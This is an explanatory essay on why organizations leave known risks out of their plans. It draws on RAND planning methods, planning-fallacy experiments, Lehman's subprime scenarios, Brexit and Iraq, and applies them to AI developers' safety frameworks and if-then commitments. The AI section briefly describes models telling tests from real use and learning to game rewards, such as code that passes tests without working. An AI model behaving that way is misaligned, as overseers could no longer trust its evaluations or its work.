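# Why organizations fail to prepare for scenarios their strategy assumes away, and lessons for AI developers

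## Plans, assumptions and contingencies

Organizations base their plans on assumptions about the future. A company may assume that customers will want its product, or an army that an ally will open its ports. Some of these assumptions turn out to be wrong, and sometimes nobody has prepared for that, even though people inside the organization knew it could happen. Psychologists, sociologists and management researchers have offered competing explanations for this failure to prepare. Since 2023 the same problem has come up for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), many of which have published policies on what they will do if their systems become dangerous.

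Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND, an American policy research institute whose staff developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that an organization's current operations or plans depend on. Dewar points out in his 2002 book of the same name that any sizeable plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, and that most are harmless because they are nearly sure to hold or because little depends on them.

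### A launch with one supplier

Suppose a company plans to launch a heater on 1 October, in time for winter. The heater needs a thermostat that only one factory makes, and the plan assumes that factory will deliver 40,000 by mid-August. Without the thermostats, the company would have to change the launch date, the design or the number of shops it sells through. This is a *load-bearing assumption*, one that would force a significant change to the plan if it proved false. The plan also assumes blue cartons, but that assumption is not load-bearing because the company could use green ones without changing the rest of the plan.

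Dewar separately asks how vulnerable an assumption is, meaning how easily events could overturn it. The heater plan depends heavily on homes still having electricity in October, but that assumption is unlikely to fail. A plan is at risk when it depends heavily on an assumption that could plausibly fail.

A *signpost* is an observable event or measurement that shows a load-bearing assumption is failing. The company might decide in advance that having fewer than 10,000 thermostats in the warehouse on 1 July is a signpost. The number and the date matter because Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous. People could interpret "the supplier seems to be struggling" however they liked.

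The company can also act before any signpost appears. It could pay the factory to run an extra shift, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. RAND calls this a *shaping action*. Or it could pay a second factory to make and test a trial batch. This is a *hedging action*, a step taken now so that the organization can cope if an assumption fails. Dewar remarks that planners find shaping actions easier to think of. The 1993 report suggests this is because, to find a hedge, planners have to treat a failure that is only plausible as though it had already happened, and plan again from there.

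A *contingency plan* consists of actions, resources and authority arranged in advance for a named condition other than the expected one. For the heater, the plan might be that if the count on 1 July falls short, the head of operations may order 25,000 thermostats from the second factory with money already set aside, and the launch goes ahead in two countries instead of five. This plan depends on the earlier hedge, because an untested factory could not deliver in time. A promise in the launch document to "explore alternative sources if necessary" would not qualify, because it comes with no tested factory and gives nobody the authority to spend money.

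### Three ways to be unprepared

Now let October arrive with no heaters in the shops and no second factory. Quite different histories could lie behind that.

Perhaps a new safety rule took the plastic in the thermostat off the market, and nobody at the company foresaw the problem because they hadn't heard of the rule.

The team may instead have considered the danger and decided not to prepare. Suppose there was a one-in-fifty chance that a flood would shut the factory that summer, and missing the winter season would cost the company $4 million. Getting a second factory ready would cost $300,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $4 million, or $80,000, so even if the second factory prevented the whole loss, it would cost far more than it saved on average. (If a $4 million loss would bankrupt the company, it has reason to pay more than the expected loss, which is why people buy insurance.) If the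 flood then happens, the company has been unlucky, but it is hard to say that it planned badly.

In the remaining case, the purchasing staff know that the factory was late with two of its last four large orders. At the same costs, a hedge that worked would pay for itself if the chance of a ruinous delay were above 7.5 percent ($300,000 divided by $4 million). Four orders are a small sample, but they hardly suggest a chance below that. But the company has already promised retailers the heaters for 1 October, and its bank lent money on the strength of winter sales. A plan that showed a serious chance of no heaters before Christmas would not have won the shelf space or the loan. So the launch document gives mid-August as the delivery date, nobody calculates whether a hedge is worth buying, and the budget includes no money for a second factory.

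The late delivery is an *assumed-away scenario*, an unfavorable condition that people in the organization knew was possible but that its plan assumes won't happen. It stays out of the plan because the strategy depends on it not happening.

A team that judges a flood too unlikely to justify a second factory and a team that leaves a late delivery out of its plan look alike to an outsider, since neither budgets for the event. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have changed the decision. If the first team learns that floods come one summer in five, it will redo its calculation and pay for the second factory. The second team has no calculation to redo, and each new sign of delay makes the omission more awkward to admit, because more people have by then relied on the delivery date. The test is imperfect. People can also arrive at a low estimate because their plan needs one, and on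 paper that looks just like a risk that somebody weighed and accepted.

Existing classifications of surprise do not quite cover the late delivery. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) divides extreme surprises into events nobody knew about, events that others knew about but the organization did not, and events that people did not believe would occur because they judged them so improbable. The purchasing staff knew about the delays and had no reason to think another one improbable.

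Steve Rayner's paper *Uncomfortable knowledge* argues that institutions can only act on a simplified, self-consistent picture of the world, and that to build one they must leave out much of what they know, especially whatever contradicts the picture. Rayner lists four strategies for keeping such knowledge away: denial, dismissal, diversion and displacement. None of them requires anyone to be dishonest or foolish. *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) argues that ignoring a problem through repeated warnings takes continual effort, in which people both seek knowledge and avoid it, and have to keep justifying this to themselves and to others. On that view, a company that commissions a study of its supplier may still be ignoring problems with that supplier.

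### Ghost scenarios

Lang and Ramírez (2024) describe a related problem in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*. They argue that executives think hard about what their organization should do but very little about the conditions it will face. Their strategy therefore contains a single, unexamined view of the future, made up of a few present trends carried forward. Lang and Ramírez call this view a *ghost scenario* because people do not see it and it may come back to trouble them.

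Their explanation draws on research on perception. In the well-known drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces in profile, a viewer can switch between the two but cannot see both at once. Similarly, managers absorbed in the heater's price and advertising are not, at that moment, looking at the trade rules that let its parts cross a border. Common planning exercises do not correct for this, because a team could complete them without asking whether these background conditions might change. A SWOT analysis (a list of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) takes today's conditions as given. A stakeholder map rates how much power each outside party has now and in one expected future. In a war game, competitors usually make their moves only within the future already under way.

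Lang and Ramírez base this claim on, by their count, 70 combined years of research, practice and teaching. They did not count how many strategies contain a ghost scenario, so the claim is best read as the observation of two experienced practitioners.

An assumed-away scenario, which somebody has looked at and left out, can turn into a ghost scenario, which nobody has looked at. Dewar describes how assumptions that planners once stated openly become part of an organization's procedures and habits, until nobody challenges them because everyone accepts them. After three more heaters, the purchasing staff who remembered the late orders may have left, and everyone else may take it for granted that thermostats arrive in mid-August.

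Pointing out an assumption may be enough if managers have never noticed it, but another report is unlikely to change much if they noticed it and needed it to be true.

### What AI developers build, and what they promise

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how they do this. The developer first gathers enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, a program learns patterns from that data by adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine what it produces. The result is a base model. In post-training, the developer refines this model, partly by rewarding outputs it wants and penalizing those it doesn't. It then tests the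 model, connects it to tools such as a web browser, and either sells access or uses the model internally.

No one writes the model's abilities in by hand. Bengio and colleagues note that training sometimes produces abilities nobody expected, and that even someone who knew every detail of how a model would be trained would struggle to forecast them. A developer therefore commits much of the money before it knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

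Developers don't write the model's aims into it either. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Training can fail to do this in at least two ways. The developer may reward a poor stand-in for what it wants, such as code that passes the tests when it wanted code that works. Or the model may learn a goal that fits all the training data but in a new situation leads to behavior the developer didn't intend. The definition includes unchecked behavior because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly tell a test from real use. Good behavior in a test is then weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. A model can also become much more capable without becoming any better aligned.

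A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had such a policy in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Most of these policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

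Nine of the twelve policies use *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The dangers listed most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

An *if-then commitment* is a promise that if a model crosses a threshold, stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his example, a model could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such help, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If the developer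 cannot do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it. Nobody can safely test for the full ability, so developers use easier tasks as proxies. They can leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

Karnofsky also writes that, to plan around such a promise, a developer would forecast when models will have the dangerous ability and staff its safety teams to finish the safeguards by then. In the terms used for the heater, that forecast is a load-bearing assumption, the capability tests are signposts, and the early work on safeguards is a hedge.

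Let *C* be the time until a model crosses the threshold, and *S* the time until the required safeguards work. If *S* is no greater than *C*, the company can keep building and selling without breaking its promise. If *S* is greater than *C*, it must either hold back for the difference, *S* − *C*, or break the promise. For example, a developer that expects *C* to be 24 months and *S* to be 18 expects to have six months to spare.

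A *capability jump* is a gain between two tests or two models that is larger than the plan allowed for. It shortens *C*. If a model reaches the threshold at 15 months, the company faces a three-month stop. A jump can also take a model past the threshold before the next test. For example, a buffer might be meant to give six months' warning, with tests every three months. If progress triples in speed, the model covers that distance in two months and may cross the threshold between tests.

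Alignment research that goes slower than hoped lengthens *S*. If the safeguards take 30 months and the threshold arrives on schedule at 24, the stop lasts six months. If the threshold also arrives early, the stop lasts fifteen. Some safeguards, such as locking up the weights, mostly take engineering and money, but others depend on discoveries. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an unsolved problem with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. Refusal is only one part of alignment, and safeguards depend even more on discoveries when the worry is the model's own conduct, as when it does AI research with little supervision. Automated research also links the two scenarios, because it could speed up capabilities more than it speeds up alignment.

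Developers face other unwelcome possibilities, such as a chip shortage or a fall in revenue, but most of those would delay the next model and leave more time for safeguards. A capability jump or slow alignment research would use that time up. Both are publicly known possibilities, so an unprepared developer could hardly say that nobody had thought of them. An if-then commitment at least puts the bad case in writing, which the heater company never did. To meet the rest of the definition of a contingency plan, it also needs resources for the safeguards or the halt, and somebody with the authority to order a halt. Of the twelve policies METR compared, eight set conditions for halting development.

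Why do organizations' plans leave out conditions that their own people know are possible? Have AI developers' plans also left out the possibility that capabilities arrive early and alignment research arrives late?

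## The view that planners misjudge the odds

One explanation is that planners sincerely misjudge the odds. They know that a supplier can be late or that prices can fall, but they think either is so unlikely this time that preparing for it seems a waste of money. On this view, they would prepare if they had a better estimate.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the best-known version of this view in 1979. They distinguished two ways of forecasting a project, which psychologists now call the *inside view* and the *outside view*. A forecaster taking the inside view estimates how long each step of the project should take, while one taking the outside view starts from how long similar projects took. People usually take the inside view of their own work, even when they know how long similar projects took. Kahneman and Tversky called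 this the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to predict one's own project from its best-case story instead of the record of similar projects.

For the heater company, the inside view might be that the thermostats will arrive by mid-August because the factory has the moulds, has hired the staff and has confirmed the date. The outside view is that the factory was late with two of its last four large orders. The facts behind the inside view may all be true, but a plan can be unlikely to succeed even if each of its steps is likely to. If delivery takes ten independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of staying on schedule, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. The record of past orders already reflects whatever went wrong, including problems nobody could have named beforehand.

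Famous overruns on large construction projects are poor evidence of what the planners believed. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. As Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) point out in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, the backers of such projects may understate the cost on purpose to win political approval. The researchers studied students instead, who had much less reason to mislead anyone.

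### When students expected to finish

In the first study, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses. They asked each student to predict three submission dates: a best guess, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis arrived.

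| | Average days from the call | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so they make the group look faster than it was. The seven-day gap between the worst-case average and the actual one is small and could be due to chance. The right-hand column is harder to dismiss. If the students had taken "as poorly as it possibly could" literally, nearly all of them should have finished by their worst-case date, but about half did not.

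The students knew something about their own pace, because those who predicted a later date generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77). Their errors were mainly predictions that were too early.

Buehler and colleagues checked whether the students had wanted to impress the researchers or were only reporting a hope. They asked 104 other students about everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and told some of them in advance that the study was about the accuracy of their predictions. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. For academic work, the students predicted they would need 5.8 days on average and took 10.7. They put their chance of finishing by the predicted date at 74 percent, but 37 percent did.

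A third study recorded students thinking aloud as they made a prediction. Plans for the task made up 71 percent of their thoughts, possible future problems 3 percent, and past problems 1 percent. When asked, most could remember missing a similar date. But independent raters judged the causes students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary, and more specific to that one task, than the causes they gave for a friend's. A student who was late because a printer broke, for example, has no reason to expect to be late again.

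Reminding people of their record was not enough to change this. In the fourth study, 123 students had to complete a computer exercise by a deadline. Some first recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before it was due. They then predicted they would take 5.3 days and took 6.3. Students who had recalled nothing did much the same, predicting 5.5 days and taking 6.8. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if this task went like the earlier ones, and describe how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their individual predictions were as far off as everyone else's, but were too pessimistic as often as too optimistic.

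The experiments in *Collaborative planning and prediction* suggest that organizations may be worse at predicting than students working alone, even though colleagues can correct each other. Groups that discussed a joint project made more optimistic predictions than their members made individually, because discussion focused them even more on what would make the project succeed. Buehler and colleagues also mention an older study of professional engineers, who consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take.

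### Writing down the bad case

A manager worried that a team is too optimistic might ask it to describe how the project could go wrong. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tried this in several ways in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*.

In their first experiment, each student picked an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic story about finishing it. The worst-case stories contained about six problems each, and the realistic ones about one problem for every two stories. Students who had written a worst case said they would finish most of a day after the deadline if it came true. But when asked when they would actually finish, they predicted 1.4 days before the deadline on average, and their predictions were statistically no different from the other groups'. One in five students in the experiment finished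 late, though none had expected to.

The students had some reason to set these stories aside, because a story in which everything goes as badly as possible is unlikely almost by definition. Both the students and outside raters found the worst cases less plausible. A later experiment tested whether plausibility mattered by asking 98 students to write stories about filing their tax returns. Those told to write a pessimistic story using events they considered highly likely expected to file 14.0 days before the deadline, and those told to write one using unlikely events expected to file 15.8 days before, a difference well within chance. Plausibility did matter for optimistic stories, where students who wrote a believable one expected to file about a week earlier than those who wrote an unbelievable one.

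Newby-Clark and colleagues then gave the same stories to other students, who predicted when the writers would file. Readers of an optimistic story said 21.6 days before the deadline, and readers of a pessimistic one said 6.4. So the pessimistic stories contained information that people were willing to use, but only about someone else. The researchers concluded that the writers disregarded the bad case because they wanted to finish early and believed they could get around any obstacle. (The readers took the stories too seriously. Those who read a pessimistic one expected the return about a week later than the writer in fact sent it.)

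Planning teams often treat discussing a bad case as preparation for it. A team can spend a day on how a thermostat order might arrive late, agree that this is plausible, and keep the same delivery date. An AI developer could likewise publish a scenario in which a model reaches a capability threshold nine months early, and still schedule its safety hiring around the original date.

The experiments are limited as evidence about organizations. Newby-Clark and colleagues studied individuals doing ordinary tasks with deadlines, and they warn that the results may not hold for groups, or for companies with formal scenario planning such as Royal Dutch/Shell. More importantly, both teams of researchers measured best guesses, but a company deciding whether to hedge needs a probability for the bad case, which planners seldom write down. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the thermostats will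 be ruinously late. Mid-August could still be the most likely delivery date, so a sensible forecaster might not change the best guess. But the second factory would be worth paying for, because in that example the hedge pays for itself when the chance of a ruinous delay is above 7.5 percent.

### The Lehman Brothers table

On 15 August 2005, three years before the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, two of its analysts issued a report on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit records. Banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. The analysts assigned probabilities to five paths for American house prices and estimated what share of the money in a typical pool would be lost under each. The table below gives their figures as reprinted in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote,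 Gerardi and Willen, 2012), with an added last column that multiplies each probability by its loss.

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% | 0.21 |
| (unnamed) | +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% | 0.48 |
| Base | slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 2.80 |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% | 1.67 |
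| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% | 0.86 |

The last column adds up to an expected loss of 6.0 percent.

Each row forecasts the loss if house prices follow that path. The analysts' forecast in the meltdown row was reasonably close, even though their data contained almost no examples of falling prices. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) report in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* that house prices fell slightly faster than 5 percent a year over the next three years, and that by late 2008 market prices implied losses of 17 to 22 percent on comparable pools. Foote and colleagues give a later estimate of about 22 percent.

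Other banks did similar work. Analysts at JPMorgan compared cities where prices had risen a lot with cities where they had barely moved. They estimated that a 20 percent fall in prices would leave 35 percent of loans behind on payments, and the actual figure was 39 percent.

Gerardi and colleagues express the rise in foreclosures (lenders seizing homes after missed payments) as the sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices multiplied by the change in house prices. Most analysts estimated the sensitivity well but misjudged the price change. The rating agency Standard & Poor's was an exception. It tested a 30 percent fall in house prices for half the loans in a pool and a 10 percent fall for the rest, and still predicted losses of only 5.8 percent, less than half of what analysts at one bank expected in the same scenario.

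A writer for the economics website Econlib (2013) was bewildered that experts could answer the hard question of how the investments would perform at given house prices, yet got the easy question of whether the unprecedented rise in prices would continue wrong. The psychological view makes this less surprising, because the experts had little reason to prefer any particular answer to the first question, whereas the second was about whether their own business would do well.

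If the meltdown's probability in the table rises from 5 to 25 percent, the other four probabilities shrink in proportion, and the loss in each row stays the same, the expected loss rises from 6.0 to 8.3 percent.

A small average loss can still mean a large loss for some investors, because the losses were not shared equally. Banks sold each pool in slices, and losses used up the lowest slice before they reached the next. Suppose one slice absorbs losses between 12 and 17 percent of the pool. Its owner gets everything back in the first four rows and nothing in the meltdown row. The chance of losing everything is the probability assigned to the meltdown row, which is 5 percent on the analysts' figures and 25 percent on the alternative ones. If the slice pays extra interest worth 10 percent of its price, it is a good purchase at 5 percent and a very bad one at 25 percent. Foote and colleagues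 note that the meltdown row was also the only one in which any of the slices with the top AAA rating were at risk.

The 5 percent probability has to be judged against what the analysts could have known in August 2005. The later fall in prices does not by itself show that it was too low, because events with a 5 percent chance still happen one time in twenty, and they tend to look obvious afterwards.

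On that evidence, it looks much too low. The analysts gave an 80 percent probability to house prices growing by about 5 percent or more a year. Foote and colleagues cite a widely circulated calculation by the economist Robert Shiller that American house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. They find nothing in the historical record to justify even the 5 percent in the base scenario. The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages, made a similar comparison. His firm found that prices had risen 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and over 7 percent a year in the next five years, so they would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to their trend. Paulson bet on a fall and made $15 billion.

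The optimists also had a historical record to cite. Analysts at another bank wrote in December 2005 that national house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. This too is an outside view, but with a different set of cases. Somebody who looked at individual regions or other countries would have found several falls. Jan Hatzius, an economist who discussed the paper by Gerardi and colleagues when they presented it, recalled that most market analysts he had spoken to knew about those other cases and still refused to believe that prices could fall across the United States. A forecaster who takes the outside view must still decide which cases count as similar, and optimism can affect that choice as much as it affects a plan. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that at the start of 2005 a person could genuinely believe that prices would not fall much.

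Even a 5 percent chance of a 17 percent loss might have justified a page on how to respond. According to Gerardi and colleagues, the Lehman analysts spent no time on the consequences of the meltdown scenario, although their own tables implied widespread defaults and downgrades, including among highly rated securities. JPMorgan's analysts kept expecting a recovery after the decline had begun. Their updates were titled "early stabilization signs" in December 2006, "Near bottom" in September 2007, and "UGLY!" in November 2007.

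### Error or deliberate misstatement

All of this assumes that forecasters believe their forecasts, but Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, argues that many do not. He distinguishes *optimism bias*, in which planners believe their own low estimates, from *strategic misrepresentation*, in which they deliberately understate costs or risks to win approval or money. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten had cost more than forecast, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost, and that professionals should learn from them.

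The heater company fits this description quite well, since an honest delivery date would have cost it the shelf space and the loan.

But the experiments with students weaken the inference from one-sided errors to lying. Those students also erred mostly in one direction, and they also failed to learn, because they blamed each late assignment on something that would not happen again. Sincere optimists and deliberate liars could therefore produce similar overruns, though they may need different remedies. Reference-class forecasting, a formal version of the outside view, might correct a planner who has never looked at the record. It is less likely to correct one who is understating the risk on purpose, since that planner has probably already looked.

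One way to distinguish sincere optimism from deliberate misrepresentation is to remove the reason to mislead and see whether the optimism remains. Buehler and colleagues came close to doing this when they told students that the study was about accuracy, and the students were still optimistic. This is good evidence that sincere optimism exists, but weaker evidence about a ministry that needs money for a bridge, because the students had no funding at stake.

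*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* draws on earlier experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. These results don't show whether planners sincerely misjudge the odds, because people paid for accuracy might be thinking harder or might have stopped pretending. In the paper's own theory, which lies between these two explanations, people sincerely expect an easy task because the expectation is pleasant, and on average the pleasure outweighs what they lose by planning badly.

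How forecasters use their own money is better evidence of what they expect. Foote and colleagues point out that executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns, which was involved in every stage of subprime lending, were major investors in two of its funds that collapsed in 2007. They also cite research finding that managers who worked on mortgage securities were no less likely than other people to buy a house at the top of the market. The banks that made and packaged the loans suffered some of the largest losses: $42.9 billion at Citigroup and $37.1 billion at Merrill Lynch by June 2008. People who secretly expected a crash would presumably have reduced their own and their banks' exposure to it.

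The economist Deborah Lucas, in a comment on the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, doubts that analysts' reports reveal what anyone believed. She writes that such reports are a sales tool, and that reporting a high probability of a crash would have amounted to advising clients to sell. She thinks many investors saw the danger and took the risk deliberately. By 2004 the extra interest that lenders demanded on risky debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, while the amount of such debt was growing sharply. To her, this suggests an unusual willingness to take risks more than a misjudgment of them.

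These arguments are partly about different people. The Bear Stearns executives who put their own savings into the funds almost certainly did not think a collapse was likely, but their investments are little evidence of what the two Lehman analysts who chose the 5 percent figure believed. The most useful evidence would be a private estimate by the same analysts, such as the probability they gave the bank's own traders. If they told the traders 20 percent and the clients 5 percent, the published figure was a misstatement, but if they told both 5 percent, it was an error.

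Even then, a bank could publish a misleading figure without anyone misstating what they believe. Suppose five analysts sincerely put the chance of a meltdown at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent, and a manager publishes only the 5 percent estimate, although the five average 15 percent. An investigator would discover this only if somebody had kept the other four estimates, and the analysts who made them may have had good reasons to keep quiet.

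## The view that preparing for failure is punished

Suppose the heater company's head of purchasing privately estimates a 20 percent chance of a ruinous thermostat delay. A second factory would then be well worth its price, but the head of purchasing may still not ask for it. Asking means putting in writing that the launch date might not hold, and the shelf space and the loan depend on that date. Four times out of five, the thermostats will arrive on time, the company will have paid $300,000 for a factory it never used, and people will remember that the head of purchasing proposed it.

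On this view, people may judge the odds correctly and still leave the preparation undone, because preparing would cost them something. It admits doubt and gives the strategy's opponents an argument, and if the disaster never comes, nobody gives them credit for having been ready. (Leaders may also worry that a backup plan will make people try less hard at the main one.)

If incentives are why organizations fail to prepare, better forecasts will change little, and two organizations facing the same event with different rewards should prepare differently. The 2016 British referendum on EU membership offers a fairly close example of two such organizations.

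### Two bodies and one referendum

On 23 June 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union. David Cameron's government, which was campaigning for Remain, had decided that departments other than the Treasury would make no formal plans for losing. Everyone in government must have known that Leave could win, since it was one of only two options on the ballot.

Two weeks after the vote, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, told MPs that the decision "was not an oversight" (Foreign Affairs Committee transcript, *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016*, 2016). Ministers had discussed the question before the campaign began. He said opponents were already calling his warnings about leaving scaremongering, and if word had leaked that departments were preparing evidence on the consequences, people would have seen it as "an unwarranted intervention in the course of the campaign".

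Hammond did not say that ministers had thought a Leave vote too unlikely to plan for. This omission matters for choosing between the two explanations, but he was defending himself after a defeat, when saying that they had expected to win would have sounded foolish.

In its report of 20 July, quoted in Foster's *Brexit* (2016), the committee called the decision "gross negligence" that had made the new government's task substantially harder. Foster also quotes a committee on national security, which wrote that the decision "indicated the prioritisation of political interests above national security".

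The Bank of England had no better information about how people would vote. It worried that investors might sell pounds and British assets after a Leave vote, and that banks might then struggle to borrow, especially in foreign currencies, and stop lending to households and businesses. In March 2016 it publicly called the referendum the most significant near-term domestic risk to financial stability.

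The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2016) describes the Bank's preparations for the vote. Banks can borrow from the Bank of England by handing over assets as security, and they had delivered enough in advance to borrow more than £250 billion. Supervisors asked the large banks to hold enough of each currency to survive a long period when nobody would lend it to them, and to report their cash positions daily instead of weekly. The Bank could also obtain foreign currency through standing agreements with other central banks. On 8 March, in a notice headed *Additional Indexed Long-Term Repo operations* (2016), it announced three extra auctions of roughly six-month loans for 14, 21 and 28 June, the last of them five days after the vote.

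Preparation for leaving the EU itself was much more limited. Oliver Letwin, the minister in charge of a new exit unit in the Cabinet Office, described this preparation to MPs on 5 July. The Foreign Affairs Committee published the session as *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016).

| On 24 June 2016 | For a financial panic | For leaving the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | More than £250 billion that banks could borrow at short notice | About 43 trade policy staff in the business department, with a new group of trade negotiators still to recruit |
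| Information | Daily reports on the large banks' cash | Published papers on the exit procedure and on alternatives to membership, with detailed facts on trade barriers still to compile |
| Next step | A loan auction on 28 June | A team to assemble, and options papers for the cabinet by 9 September |

Carney (2016), *Statement from the Governor of the Bank of England*, announced the support available on the morning of the result. By 1 July the pound had fallen 9 percent and British banks' shares had fallen 20 percent on average, but the banks' overall cost of raising money was roughly unchanged and the markets stayed orderly. The Bank then cancelled an extra capital requirement it had announced in March, which gave banks room to lend up to £150 billion more.

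The banks borrowed very little of the money on offer. At the auction after the vote, they bid for £6.3 billion and received £3.1 billion, according to Financial Reporter's *BoE provides £3.1bn of additional funds to banks*. Perhaps they stayed calm because they knew they could borrow the rest. Or the shock may have been too mild to test the plan, since bank shares fell only a little over half as much as the Bank's earlier stress tests implied.

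### Why the incentives differed

The Bank has a legal duty to find and reduce risks to the financial system. It was not trying to win the referendum, and MPs would have blamed it for a banking panic whichever side won, so being caught without a plan was the greater danger.

Ministers were trying to win the referendum, and as Hammond said, a leaked plan that described a painful exit would have looked like scaremongering. He didn't mention the possibility that a leaked plan for a smooth exit might have hurt the Remain campaign more, by making it look safe to leave.

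Civil servants do plan for some unwelcome political results. The committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, pointed out that they prepare for a possible new government before every general election, and that this work never leaks. Sir Simon McDonald, the Foreign Office's most senior official, replied that an election can replace the government, whereas this government was going to stay in office. Another difference supports the argument from incentives. Officials prepare for both parties at every election, so nobody reads the work as a sign that the prime minister expects to lose. There was no such custom before the referendum, so an order to prepare would have been news.

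Letwin defended the decision on practical grounds, saying that the result brought in a new prime minister on whom nobody could have imposed an earlier negotiating strategy. Blunt answered that Cameron had promised to stay whatever the result. Letwin's defence also applies only to the negotiating strategy. That summer, his unit was recruiting staff, collecting facts and writing options papers for a prime minister the party had not yet chosen. If that work was useful before anyone knew who would lead the country, officials could have started it before the vote.

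The comparison is imperfect because the two jobs differed in urgency as well as politics. Markets would react within hours, while an exit would take years, and Hammond told the committee that he did not see the need for earlier planning. The Treasury's example partly supports his point, because it belonged to the same campaigning government and still planned for a panic alongside the Bank, though its plan also fit the government's warnings that leaving would be dangerous. But a lack of urgency is a poor reason to delay hiring specialist negotiators, since they take years to train.

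The Bank's own growth forecast, published in May, also left out the bad case by assuming, as was the convention, that voters would choose Remain (Carney, 2016, *Uncertainty, the economy and policy*). An organization can therefore leave an unwelcome condition out of its central forecast and still be ready for it, provided another part of the organization has the job of preparing.

The incentive explanation fits what happened next less well. Theresa May's government said it would walk away from the negotiations rather than accept a bad deal. Visible preparations would have made that threat more believable, so the government had a reason to prepare openly. Yet in March 2017 the Foreign Affairs Committee found no evidence of serious contingency planning for leaving without a deal, and warned against repeating the previous year's mistake (Regulation Tomorrow, 2017). Either ministers had prepared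 and were hiding it from the committee, or something besides the fear of weakening their own case kept them from preparing.

### Iraq after the invasion

The American government's civilian planning for Iraq in 2003 relied on assumptions that its senior policymakers shared. RAND's *After Saddam* names several: Iraqis would greet American forces as liberators, the country would become stable once the main fighting ended, and Iraqi ministries would keep working. If these assumptions held, the United States could hand over the running of the country quickly and would need fewer soldiers to keep order, but a collapse of the ministries or an insurgency would require a far larger effort. Nora Bensahel, one of the RAND researchers, found that the planners had prepared no alternative. Her paper *Mission Not Accomplished* (2006) lists the lack of contingency planning among the main faults of the process,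 along with excessive optimism and poor cooperation between agencies.

People inside the government disputed the assumptions before the war, most famously over troop numbers. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told a Senate committee that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told a House committee that such estimates were "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to imagine needing more troops to keep order than to win the war. Cost was just as sensitive. In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, the president's chief economic adviser, had said publicly that a war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion, and other officials quickly gave lower figures. Lindsey had left the White House by the end of the year, as part of a wider change of the economic team.

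Such estimates were unwelcome because they were also arguments against the invasion. Members of Congress who would support a short war might hesitate over an occupation that needed several hundred thousand soldiers. An official who asked for money to prepare for one would therefore have seemed to be questioning the decision to invade. Other officials could also see how their superiors had treated Shinseki's estimate.

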